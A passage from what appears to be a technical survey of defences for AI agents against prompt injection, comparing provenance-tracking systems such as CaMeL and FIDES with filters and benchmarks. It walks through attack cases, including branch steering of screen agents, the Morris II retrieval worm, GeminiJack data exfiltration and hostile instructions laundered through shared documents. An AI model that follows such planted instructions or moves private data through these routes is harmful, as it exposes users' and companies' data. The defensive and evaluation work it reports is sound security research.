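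Utility in these tests may be low partly because CaMeL's prompts don't suit models and adapters its developers didn't choose. But when Garby and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the policies, completions fell by 14, to 18 of 48 runs. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, they fell from 34 to 18. The 48 runs are three repetitions of 16 tasks, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

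Their results also show how much of CaMeL's security comes from the fixed program. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or a file that the program for the user's task would not normally contain. With the policies off, the fixed program alone stopped the attack in 338 of the 340 finished runs of these combinations across both models. Among the runs that finished, turning on the policies prevented at most one further success with GPT-5.2 and four with MiMo.

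The policies may be more worthwhile than these results suggest, because AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to beat a fixed program. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on manipulating the values, as in the run with the outsider's address, and only the policy can block that. For the same reason, zero successes in 629 attempts shows little about attacks designed for CaMeL.

CaMeL also uses more tokens and time than an undefended agent. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. *AttriGuard* (2026), another paper about a rival defence, reports an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B, which it describes as 10 to 100 times slower than an undefended agent. Tasks in which CaMeL rewrites a failing program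 several times affect an average more than a median, which may explain part of the gap between the token and time increases.

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so it may make many model calls running a program that was bound to fail. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the program before running it. It maps every path that execution could take, with the provenance of each argument, and uses a model checker to search the map for policy violations. In the audit example, it could detect in advance that the recipient would come from the quarantined model. If it finds a forbidden path, it describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. Decisions that depend on specific values, such as whether an address belongs to a permitted reader, must still wait until the program runs.

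### FIDES plans one step at a time

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, also keeps untrusted text in variables and processes it with a quarantined model. But its planner chooses each tool call after receiving the result of the previous one, as ordinary agents do, rather than writing the whole program in advance.

FIDES gives the planner's context its own label. When a tool returns data, FIDES hides only the parts whose labels would make the context more restrictive. The planner might see that three emails arrived and when, with variable names in place of their subjects and bodies. For the audit request, FIDES would extract the recipient's address from Anna's message into a variable and pass the variable to the email tool, so the planner's context would stay trusted. If the operator required a trusted recipient, FIDES would still block the email or ask the user.

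The planner can also open a variable and read it. This lets it do tasks whose steps depend on what it reads, such as working through a to-do list. But reading the variable makes the planner's context untrusted, and from then on it can't take actions that require trust.

Costa and colleagues also propose making the quarantined model answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no. FIDES includes the format in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source where it would refuse free text. A meeting request in a stranger's email could then lead to a calendar entry. The attacker can still make the answer wrong, but can't use it to deliver an instruction. The AgentDojo tests didn't use this feature.

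| AgentDojo environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

These are the shares of legitimate tasks completed with GPT-4o and no attack. The unweighted averages are 84% for the unprotected agent, 42% for the basic agent with checks and 50% for FIDES, so hiding data recovers only 8 of the 42 points lost to the checks. Travel is the exception. Many of its tools may run in an untrusted context, so the checks rarely blocked the basic agent, and FIDES gained little from hiding data but still had to handle variables. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons better about variables, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks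 grew from 8 to 16 points.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES without its checks, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's scoring had found three successes against the full system, but the researchers reclassified them after reading the transcripts, because the policy had either blocked the action or explicitly allowed it. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES needs its checks, because nothing else stops the planner from opening a hostile email and following its instructions.

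Costa and colleagues say that FIDES's extra queries add tokens and delay, but they don't give a token count. Kolluri and colleagues later built an agent on FIDES and tested it on browsing tasks, where it took about as many turns as an unprotected agent.

### What the guarantee assumes

Both systems guarantee that the agent follows its rules if the labels are right. They trust the user, the planning model, the system prompt, and the tools and their descriptions. The guarantee therefore does not cover direct injection, jailbreaks or hostile tool descriptions. It also does not cover the model's ordinary mistakes. For example, an agent that misunderstands a request can delete the wrong file without breaking a rule.

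Somebody also has to decide which data is untrusted. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. That gives a clear baseline, but a company has no list of the places where future attacks will appear. If it trusts calendar locations and an attacker finds a way to write to them, the injection is labeled trusted and passes every check. For confidentiality, the researchers treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although people may have shared the email more widely.

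### When the steps depend on untrusted content

CaMeL's fixed program is hardest to write for tasks in which the agent must read something before it can decide what to do. The privileged model may try to cover every possibility, which can bring back the original vulnerability. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, one task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In two attacked runs, the privileged model wrote a program that could perform whichever action the file named. The program was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but the attacker could still choose which tools it called.

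Agents that operate a screen face this difficulty constantly, because each click depends on what the last one revealed. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the privileged model write a program with branches for what might appear. The program repeatedly queries a quarantined vision model about what is on the screen, checks the answer against an expected state, such as a visible cookie notice, and takes the branch written for that state.

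| Average per program | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL adapted to computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

On the OSWorld benchmark of computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. It improved the performance of some small open models by up to 19%. The scores are the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so for *k* above 1 they apply in practice only if somebody can tell which attempt worked.

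An attacker can also target any branch in the program. In what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, a web page misleads the vision model about what is on the screen, so that the program takes a branch the attacker prefers. In their demonstration, the agent mistook advertisements for cookie notices and clicked them. The program did nothing outside its plan, so control-flow integrity held.

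Label policies don't help much here. A rule can restrict an email tool's recipient, but "click at this position" might close a notice or delete an account. Foerster and colleagues ran their system without such policies and instead tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model. Their attacks exposed weaknesses in both checks. Both also rely once again on judging content, so they can reduce the risk but can't guarantee protection.

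COBRA, from *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), checks the web requests and tool calls that result from an agent's clicks, because these show what an action does and the clicks alone do not. It uses an approved map of each site to tell one operation from another, so a rule could allow the agent to read posts on a site but not to change account settings. The paper lists what this still misses, including the meaning of free text, hidden effects of a valid request, and desktop programs whose actions never pass through COBRA.

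### Labels that spread until everything is restricted

Under the join rule, combining data can only make a label more restrictive. Suppose an assistant summarises 20 email threads, each with different participants. The user is probably the only person who may read all 20, so the assistant can't send anyone else the summary, even if the user only wants to share one paragraph that came from a single thread.

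*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. In the extreme case, every value carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. This is less of a problem in ordinary programs because they keep data in separate variables and files, whereas a model reads one stream of tokens that may mix many sources. Hiding data in variables restores some of that separation, but a model that must compare or summarise several sources still mixes them.

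One remedy Costa and colleagues mention is to identify which messages influenced the model's answer, then regenerate the answer from those messages alone. The new answer needs only their labels because the model read nothing else. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes soft labels, which estimate how much information an output contains from each source. An output that drew almost nothing from a stranger's email could then avoid the full restriction. However, a few characters can matter a great deal. A system that ignored small influences could ignore one that changed the bank account number on a payment.

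Other systems track influence only where it matters most. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. This should cause fewer unnecessary blocks, provided the designers correctly identify the sensitive arguments.

### Leaks through control flow

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. For example, it might send a routine reminder only if the user's bank balance is above a certain amount. The reminder doesn't mention the balance, but anyone who sees whether it arrives learns something about the balance. Fourteen such yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN.

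CaMeL tries to prevent this by treating an action inside a branch as dependent on whatever the branch tested. Garby and colleagues found two gaps. The interpreter updates labels only for the branch that runs, but skipping a branch can also reveal information. CaMeL's procedure for retrying a failed program is also outside the part that tracks labels, so whether a policy blocked one attempt can affect the next, and enough repetitions could reveal a whole secret. The researchers demonstrated these gaps by analysing the code, and don't report any real theft that used them.

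FIDES deliberately doesn't block control-flow leaks. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secret data doesn't flow directly to places where outsiders can read it. They argue that closing the indirect routes too would essentially bar an agent that had read anything secret from using any tool with publicly visible effects. This compromise seems sensible for an agent that handles ordinary office documents, since leaking a document one bit at a time is slow. It's less sensible when the secret is a single bit, such as whether a medical test was positive.

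Garby and colleagues instead built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes it on, including operations that call a model. They proved that secret inputs can't affect public results, except through whether the program finishes, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The interpreter covered by the proof is the one that runs the agent, so there is no separate retry code that could leak information. The proof can't show that the operator chose the right labels.

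To avoid retries on real data, their agent tests its program on an artificial copy of its environment until it works, and only then runs it on the real one. Before any outside data arrives, the agent can also mark in the program that a particular untrusted value may be used in a sensitive action. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs with enforcement on, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models, both on a task that involved making whatever payment a file specifies. Both succeeded because of the advance permissions. Without them, the system would have blocked the payment, but it would also have blocked every legitimate payment of the same kind.

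### Who writes the rules, and who says yes

CaMeL's developers concede that users have to write security policies and keep them up to date. This worries Willison. After two decades of involvement in application security, he still hasn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service, and he doubts that ordinary users will do better.

CaMeLoT makes it easier to state policies about a whole task, such as that the agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL's own policies each apply to a single tool call, so they cannot easily express such requirements. A language model can translate CaMeLoT's rules from plain English into logic, but someone who understands the logic still needs to check the translation, because CaMeLoT would enforce a mistranslated rule exactly as written. CaMeLoT may also reject safe programs, because it assumes that a loop could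 run any number of times.

When a policy can't settle a case, the system usually asks the user. Willison warned in 2023 that people who see too many such questions learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. In the audit example, only the user's answer can stop the report from reaching the outsider, so a user who says yes out of habit lets it through.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels can reduce the number of requests for user approval, and that earlier comparisons missed this benefit. Those comparisons measured protected agents on tasks they could finish without any approval, but let the unprotected agent act without approval too. Many products instead ask the user before every consequential action. With o3-mini and no approvals available, an agent that needs approval for every such action completes 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, while FIDES completes 50.1%. Provenance tracking therefore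 greatly reduces utility compared with an agent that acts freely, but increases it compared with one that has to ask each time.

Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that needs fewer approvals. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals over the whole benchmark, against FIDES's 36.8, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a set of browsing tasks on copies of GitLab and Reddit, it needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Those tasks only involve posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

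PRUDENTIA asks users fewer questions partly because it has them endorse data instead of approving actions. If an email contains ten to-do items, the user can declare the email trustworthy once, and the agent then carries out all ten. But if an attacker wrote one of the items, the endorsement authorises that one too. Users may read each question more carefully when there are fewer of them, which would offset some of this risk. The experiments can't show whether they do, because Kolluri and colleagues tested no human users and assumed that people would approve legitimate requests and stop attacks.

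## Keeping provenance across tools, websites and agents

CaMeL and FIDES keep provenance labels inside the program that runs one agent. But companies move text between agents through shared documents, mailboxes and third-party tools, which often store the text without its label.

### How a stranger's text becomes a company document

Suppose a company has a mail agent that summarises incoming email and a purchasing agent that pays suppliers. Both agents track provenance correctly. A stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to pay one supplier's invoices into a new account, and the mail agent copies that instruction into its weekly summary.

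| Step | Label on the text |
|---|---|
| The mail agent reads the email | Untrusted |
| The mail agent writes the summary | Untrusted, because the email influenced it |
| The mail agent saves the summary as a shared document | None, because the document holds only text, an author and a date |
| The purchasing agent opens the document | Trusted, because the author is a company account |

The purchasing agent's sink check now allows the payment, although neither agent has broken its rules. The mail agent checked that everyone with access to the document was allowed to read the summary, but it had no rule about what another agent might do after reading it.

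### Memory and retrieval stores

A single agent can also lose a label when it saves notes for later sessions, as many agents do. If an agent saves a conclusion drawn from a web page and later loads it as its own note, the page's author can influence work that has nothing to do with the page. The memory therefore has to store a label with each note. But if the agent loads all its notes at the start of every session, one untrusted note makes every later session untrusted. The agent would do better to leave untrusted notes in variables, as FIDES does with emails, until a task needs them.

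In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software converts each stored document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It converts the user's question in the same way and gives the model the documents with the most similar vectors. Similarity doesn't measure trustworthiness, so a stranger can get text into the model's context by writing about the right subject. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a 2025 paper, warns that an email assistant may retrieve any document in the user's mailbox unless its designers restrict it.

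Brodt and colleagues' table of documented attacks lists Morris II, EchoLeak and GeminiJack as relying on a retrieval store, but not Zombie Agent, a January 2026 attack on ChatGPT. Text in a retrieval store has an effect only when a question brings it up, whereas a note that the agent loads every time can have an effect whatever the question.

### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built an email assistant that automatically saves each email it receives in a retrieval store, and wrote a worm for it. Storing the worm's email does nothing by itself, so they call this kind of spread passive. Later, when the user asks for help with another message, the assistant retrieves the stored email because it seems relevant. The model then copies the injected instruction into the new message, along with private details from other retrieved emails. When the user sends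 the message, the recipient's assistant stores it too.

The test used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The worm compromised about one new assistant for every five emails the model generated. The experiment was done entirely in a laboratory, and the worm's spread through real email would depend on how many people use such assistants. If every recipient in the test had one but only one in ten did in practice, the worm would need about 50 emails for each new victim. Many assistants also show the user a draft before sending it, so the user might notice the extra text.

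Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that flags suspicious similarities between a model's input and output. It caught every worm in their tests, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The filter works because a worm has to copy itself, so it could miss an injection that steals data once and doesn't spread.

Morris II also shows why trusting colleagues' email is risky. A stranger sends the original message, but the next copy comes from a real colleague's account, so an assistant that trusts internal email would mislabel it. A rule restricting who may read each email would protect better against the theft, because the recipient usually has no right to read the other emails the assistant retrieved. However, it would also block many legitimate replies that draw on several conversations.

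### GeminiJack

GeminiJack was a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, and in Vertex AI Search, its platform for building search tools. Noma Security found it in June 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, an outsider could put instructions in a shared document, calendar event or email. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, the system retrieved the instructions and the model followed them. The model searched the data the employee could access, and displaying its answer sent the results to the attacker.

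Access control didn't stop this, because the employee was allowed to read everything the model found. The system also needed a rule limiting what outside documents could influence, so that they could contribute facts to an answer but couldn't trigger a search or a transfer of data.

Google changed how Vertex AI Search and Gemini Enterprise interact with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model workflows or retrieval as Gemini Enterprise. That removes one route from a shared document to a model. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't mention any provenance labels in the new design, and Gemini Enterprise still has to read company documents to be useful.

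SecurityWeek describes data that attackers could have obtained, and Infosecurity Magazine reports no theft. But OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, explains its classification by saying the malfunction "directly led to harm".

### Labels for parties that distrust each other

A single company can impose one set of labels on all its systems, but separate companies each want to control their own data. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) addresses this problem with labels that record who owns each restriction as well as who may read the data. For example, {patient: patient, hospital} means that the patient owns the data and allows the patient and the hospital to read it.

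In one example, medical researchers use a statistics package that another firm wrote. The researchers don't want the firm to leak their patients' records, and the firm doesn't want the researchers to see its database.

| Data | Label | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records prepared for the study | {researchers: researchers, firm} | Researchers and firm |
| The firm's database | {firm: firm} | Firm |
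| Result computed from both | {researchers: researchers, firm; firm: firm} | Firm |

The result keeps both owners' restrictions, so only the firm can read it at first. The firm can then lift its own restriction, which lets the researchers read the result. It can't lift the researchers' restriction, so it can't pass the result to anyone else. The simpler labels that Costa and colleagues use list only one set of readers. They don't record who imposed each restriction, so an owner can't lift only its own.

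Myers and Liskov also described the problem with the shared document. In their model, when a program writes a value to a storage location, the value loses its own label, and anyone who reads it back gets the location's label instead. Writing is therefore safe only if the location's label is at least as restrictive as the value's. Their 1997 rules concern who may read data, but the same reasoning applies to trust. The mail agent should save its summary only somewhere that other agents treat as untrusted, such as a separate folder.

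The model depends on reliable authentication and a platform that enforces the labels. The researchers and the firm don't have to trust each other's programs, but both must trust the platform that runs them. Two companies whose agents exchange messages over the internet usually have no such platform.

### What the other system has to do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, is where many of these exchanges now happen. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the software kits for it. A developer who connects an agent to outside systems has four main options:

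| Option | What the other system has to do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everything from outside as untrusted | Nothing | Available to any developer |
| Carry labels in metadata | Attach correct labels and keep them through every copy and summary | Draft proposals for MCP |
| Sign the origin | Protect a key and sign what it sends | Common for email, draft designs for agent tools |
| Enforce rules at a gateway | Route all relevant traffic through it | Gateways in use, draft designs for security checks |

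Treating everything as untrusted is the safest choice when the developer knows nothing about the other system. In the supplier example, the purchasing agent would treat the shared document as untrusted even though a company account wrote it, and would have to ask a person before every payment based on a company document, including the genuine ones.

### What MCP carries

Since March 2025, an MCP server has been able to attach four hints to each tool: whether the tool changes anything, whether the change could be destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. The hints describe the tool, so they don't record who wrote a particular email it returns.

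The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't enforce the hints that servers give about their tools. In a March post, its maintainers explain that an agent's software must treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can claim that a tool only reads files when it actually deletes them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server gives no hints, the standard treats the tool as potentially dangerous, but products differ in how strictly they follow this default.

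According to the post, the risk also depends on which tools an agent has together. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A tool that searches email may be harmless until the user adds another company's tool that can post to the web. An agent's software could use the hints to detect this combination and block outgoing messages once the agent has read untrusted text, but the hints themselves would not enforce the block.

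Staff at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed trust and sensitivity labels for data sent over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The proposal was still a draft in a July 2026 list from the MCP project. The server would supply the labels, so a malicious server could supply false ones. A company that runs both the client and the server can add labels now, because MCP already lets developers add their own metadata fields, but other companies' software will ignore fields it doesn't recognise.

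Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, similarly had no standard field in that year's specification for recording which sources had influenced an answer. Messages could, however, carry arbitrary metadata, and an agent could sign the card describing itself.

### Why a signature is not enough

A digital signature proves that the holder of a key signed exactly this text, which prevents an outsider from forging a message from the purchasing department or altering one on the way. It doesn't prove that the text is safe to obey. Mail servers, for example, already sign email on behalf of their domains, so a criminal who owns a domain can send correctly signed injections from it.

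An honest signer can also pass on hostile text. If the mail agent signs its summary, the purchasing agent can verify the signature, but the summary still contains the stranger's instruction. The email's own signature doesn't help because it covers the email's exact words, which the summary changes.

Signing the label together with the text is more useful. The mail agent could sign a statement that its summary contains untrusted material, and the purchasing agent could refuse any document without a signed label. Nobody could then change the label unnoticed, and the signature would show which agent had signed a false one. The purchasing agent would still need a rule about which agents' labels to trust.

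### Gateways

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification for a gateway, a server that sits between agents and their tools. The gateway intercepts tool calls, scans responses and signs messages, among other checks.

A gateway could also keep labels for systems that have nowhere to store them. When the mail agent saves a document after reading outside email, the gateway could record that document as untrusted, then apply the label when the purchasing agent opens it. The document store wouldn't need to change. But if an employee pasted the summary into a new document without going through the gateway, the label would be lost again.

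Unless the agent reports which emails it used, the gateway also has to give everything the agent writes the combined label of everything it has read.

In the July 2026 version of MCP, requests now carry a header naming the method, so a gateway can route them without inspecting the whole message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That header is not enough for a provenance check, which also depends on the arguments and on what the agent read earlier. The new version also drops the protocol's session identifier (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so a gateway needs some other way to link two calls, such as a payment and an email from ten minutes earlier.

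### Website origins in Chrome

Browsers already track a kind of provenance. They keep track of each page's origin, which is roughly the site it came from, and normally don't let code from one origin read another origin's data. An agent that can read and click on every site where the user is logged in could still carry data from one origin to another.

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Google's approach, called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function decides which origins are relevant and sorts them into a read-only set and a read-writable set. The agent can read pages from both sets, but can click and type only on pages from the read-writable set. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including frames from unrelated origins inside an allowed page, which would exclude many adverts.

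Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a basket at an online supermarket. The recipe site is read-only and the supermarket is read-writable. A hostile comment under the recipe can't make the agent open the user's webmail unless the gating function approves that origin. But it can still make the agent add the wrong items to the basket, since the task requires data to flow from the recipe to the supermarket.

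An origin identifies a site, not an author, so the comment has the same origin as the recipe. Parker lists user reviews among the places where injections can appear, and Chrome can't exclude a review by its origin without also excluding the shop. The design therefore does more to limit where an attack can spread than to limit what the agent reads on an allowed site.

The browser enforces the sets, but deciding what belongs in them takes judgement. When the agent wants to visit a new origin, a separate model checks whether the visit is relevant to the task. That model doesn't read web content, so a page can't give it instructions directly. Ordinary code also restricts web addresses written by the agent to known public ones, because an address can contain private data. Chrome asks the user before purchases and other sensitive actions.

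At launch, Chrome tracked only the read-writable set. In December 2025 it therefore limited where an agent could act, but the separate limits on what the agent could read were still planned. Google measures attack success rates when it changes these defences, but Parker doesn't publish any.

### Agents that work from screenshots

A screenshot combines a page, its adverts and any other open windows in one image. The browser records which site each frame came from, but the image doesn't include this information. When Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer use, they therefore treated the whole screen as untrusted and never showed it to the planning model.

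Checking the screenshot against the page's code recovered some of this provenance. When an advert in a static Google banner posed as a cookie notice, the code identified the frame as an advertisement, so the check caught the attack. With HTML5 banners, a cookie frame replaced the advertisement frame, and the check failed. Chrome's design would presumably prevent this attack if the advert came from an unrelated origin and Chrome enforced the read-only set. Desktop programs don't have website origins, so that approach doesn't work for them.

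The system exists as research code, and its results depend heavily on how many attempts the agent gets. The figure of 57% of a frontier model's performance comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. With the protection, the agent completed 62 of them (57%) within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first.

The 19% improvement for a small model has the same limitation. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 24.4% of the benchmark without protection and 29.0% with it, but the protected agent had three attempts. On its first attempt, counted in the same way, the protected agent completed 22.0%, slightly less than the unprotected agent.

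The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because its planner had to reprocess the whole history at every step. The extra computation made little difference to the success rate within five attempts on 60 tasks with UI-TARS, which was 65.0% for CaMeL and 66.7% for FIDES.

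## Choosing between filtering and provenance for a given system

A company protecting an assistant should first look at what the assistant can read and do, since removing a capability it doesn't need may protect it better than either filtering or provenance tracking. If a serious risk remains, the company can compare the two defences on its own tasks.

### List the sources, the private data and the sinks

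The company needs three lists. The first covers every source a stranger can write to, such as incoming email, web pages and shared documents. The second covers the private data the system can reach, and the third covers the system's sinks.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that a single tool can combine untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out, which together let an attacker steal the data. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes. Willison also counts loading an image or showing the user a link as ways to send data out, because the web address can contain the data. A company that listed only its agent's tools could miss these two routes.

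Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as human approval. Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it includes actions like deleting a file or paying a bill, even if no data leaves the company.

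Meta gives an example of restricting each property. A public travel assistant reads the web and holds the customer's details, so a person confirms every booking, and the assistant opens only web addresses that came from trusted sources. A research agent that sends requests across the web uses a browser with no logged-in accounts. An internal coding agent works on production systems, so software filters its inputs by author.

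An agent can also change which properties it has mid-session, by researching on the web first and then turning off outside communication before it opens internal files. But if it saves a note containing a stranger's text, a later session that reads the note also has property A.

At this stage the company should remove any capability the job doesn't require. An assistant that only drafts replies doesn't need permission to send them, and a summariser rarely needs to display external images. The Rule of Two is meant to prevent the worst results, and Meta says it doesn't cover lesser ones, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

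### Test four configurations

The company then runs the same tasks with no defence, with a filter, with provenance rules, and with both. The runs with no defence show how well the model resists attacks by itself. Comparing the last two configurations shows how much a filter adds to the provenance rules, which can be much less than the filter achieves alone.

The attacker should have the same attacking model, number of tries and feedback against each configuration, but should develop new attacks each time. Reusing attacks that worked on the undefended agent would make every defence look better than it is.

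*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap automated attacker that would suit this test. A language model keeps a ranked list of the injections tried so far, analyses why some did better than others, and writes a new one. Each new injection is scored by how many of several users' tasks it hijacks, and the process repeats for a small, fixed number of rounds. The attacker is not told which defence it faces. Scoring on several tasks is realistic for planted text, because the person who plants it can't know what each reader will ask their agent to do.

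Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but searching for attacks raised the success rate to 28.0%. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent. The search raised the rate against all of them except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make.

A test has to run long enough to find weaknesses that appear only after many rounds of attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes direct attacks that ran for 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on a model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed, so they would have passed a 200-round test. An output filter in the same study leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, which suggests that checking a system's output can be easier than judging its input.

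Testing a defense with a single handwritten attack isn't enough either. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent cut the mean success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specially for Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so 4.2% is the more useful figure, and a proper search might find a stronger attack than either.

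The test tasks should match what users ask for. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much the user specifies. A user can name the action and all its details, name the action but leave the details to a document ("pay the attached bill"), or leave even the action to the document ("do what this email asks"). Attacks succeeded much more often with the last kind of request. A test that uses only precise requests would therefore understate the risk to users who delegate more.

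The company should report six results for each configuration:

1. **Compromise.** This is the share of attack goals reached, with theft and distorted answers counted separately. Showing reliably that a defence cuts the rate from 10% to 5% takes about 430 independent attack goals per configuration.
2. **Utility.** Testers should measure it with and without attacks. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, PromptGuard 2 let the agent work normally until an attack arrived. It then discarded the entire tool output, so an attacker who couldn't hijack the agent could still stop it from working.
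3. **False blocks.** Somebody has to read the failed runs to find the cause. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Rishika Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine harmless tasks that agents failed more often with a filter on. The filter had removed something necessary in two of them, and the agent had made its own mistake in the other seven.
4. **Approvals per task.** With o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on AgentDojo, and FIDES needed 18.8, as Kolluri and colleagues found. Their totals cover only completed tasks. In failed runs the agents often kept retrying forbidden actions, and a real user would have to answer those requests too.
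5. **Latency.** A median shows the usual delay, but the slowest tasks may decide whether people keep using the assistant.
6. **Cost.** Bhagwatkar and colleagues report a mean of 13,463 input tokens for CaMeL and a median of 3,643, so a few expensive tasks must raise the average. The total should also include the hours staff spend on writing rules or reviewing alarms.

All four configurations need the same policy on approvals. Otherwise, the undefended agent will seem more useful partly because nobody made it ask.

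### Why public benchmarks can't settle the choice

A company might hope to skip this work by comparing published scores. Bhagwatkar and colleagues show why that is risky. They built two simple filters by prompting a language model. One removes unnecessary private data from a tool call before it runs. The other, the Sanitizer, rewrites each tool's output without anything that looks like an injection. The Sanitizer nearly eliminated successful attacks on three of the four benchmarks they used with GPT-4o:

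| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | With the Sanitizer | Problem with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | Some injections overwrite information the user's task needs |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | It gives the agent the attacker's tools even if the agent didn't choose them |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | It has no measure of utility |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0% | It had no attacks of its own, so the researchers added them |

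The paper's abstract claims "perfect security" on all four, but the 16.3% contradicts that. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to attack tools whose actions look harmless, and Agent Security Bench counts any use of those tools as a successful attack.

On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer and CaMeL both have an attack success rate of zero, but the agent completes 74% of its tasks with the Sanitizer and 54% with CaMeL. The Sanitizer was also 2.5 times as fast in a timed comparison. These results favour the filter, but two scores of zero can't show which defence is more secure, and the researchers copied CaMeL's score from its developers because they couldn't fully reproduce it.

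The flaws in Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo are large enough to change conclusions. When agents in Agent Security Bench could choose their own tools, the attack success rate without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%, so most of the measured successes came from the benchmark's design. In AgentDojo, one check failed an agent that had sent the right message if it had also sent another. Correcting such checks and moving the injections raised utility under attack from 61% to 72%.

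Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked the Sanitizer in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The standard attack never succeeded. Injections disguised as trustworthy background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and ten rounds of adaptive rewriting brought the total success rate to 30%. Against PromptArmor, another filter that uses a language model, the total was 75.5%. They did not run the same attack on CaMeL, so the study lacks the comparison between filtering and provenance tracking that a buyer needs most.

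The ranking of defenses also depends on the tasks. Progent combined strong security with high utility on AgentDojo, but *AgentDyn* reports that it lost much of its utility on open-ended tasks. On those tasks, two filters, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, blocked so much harmless material that utility fell drastically.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

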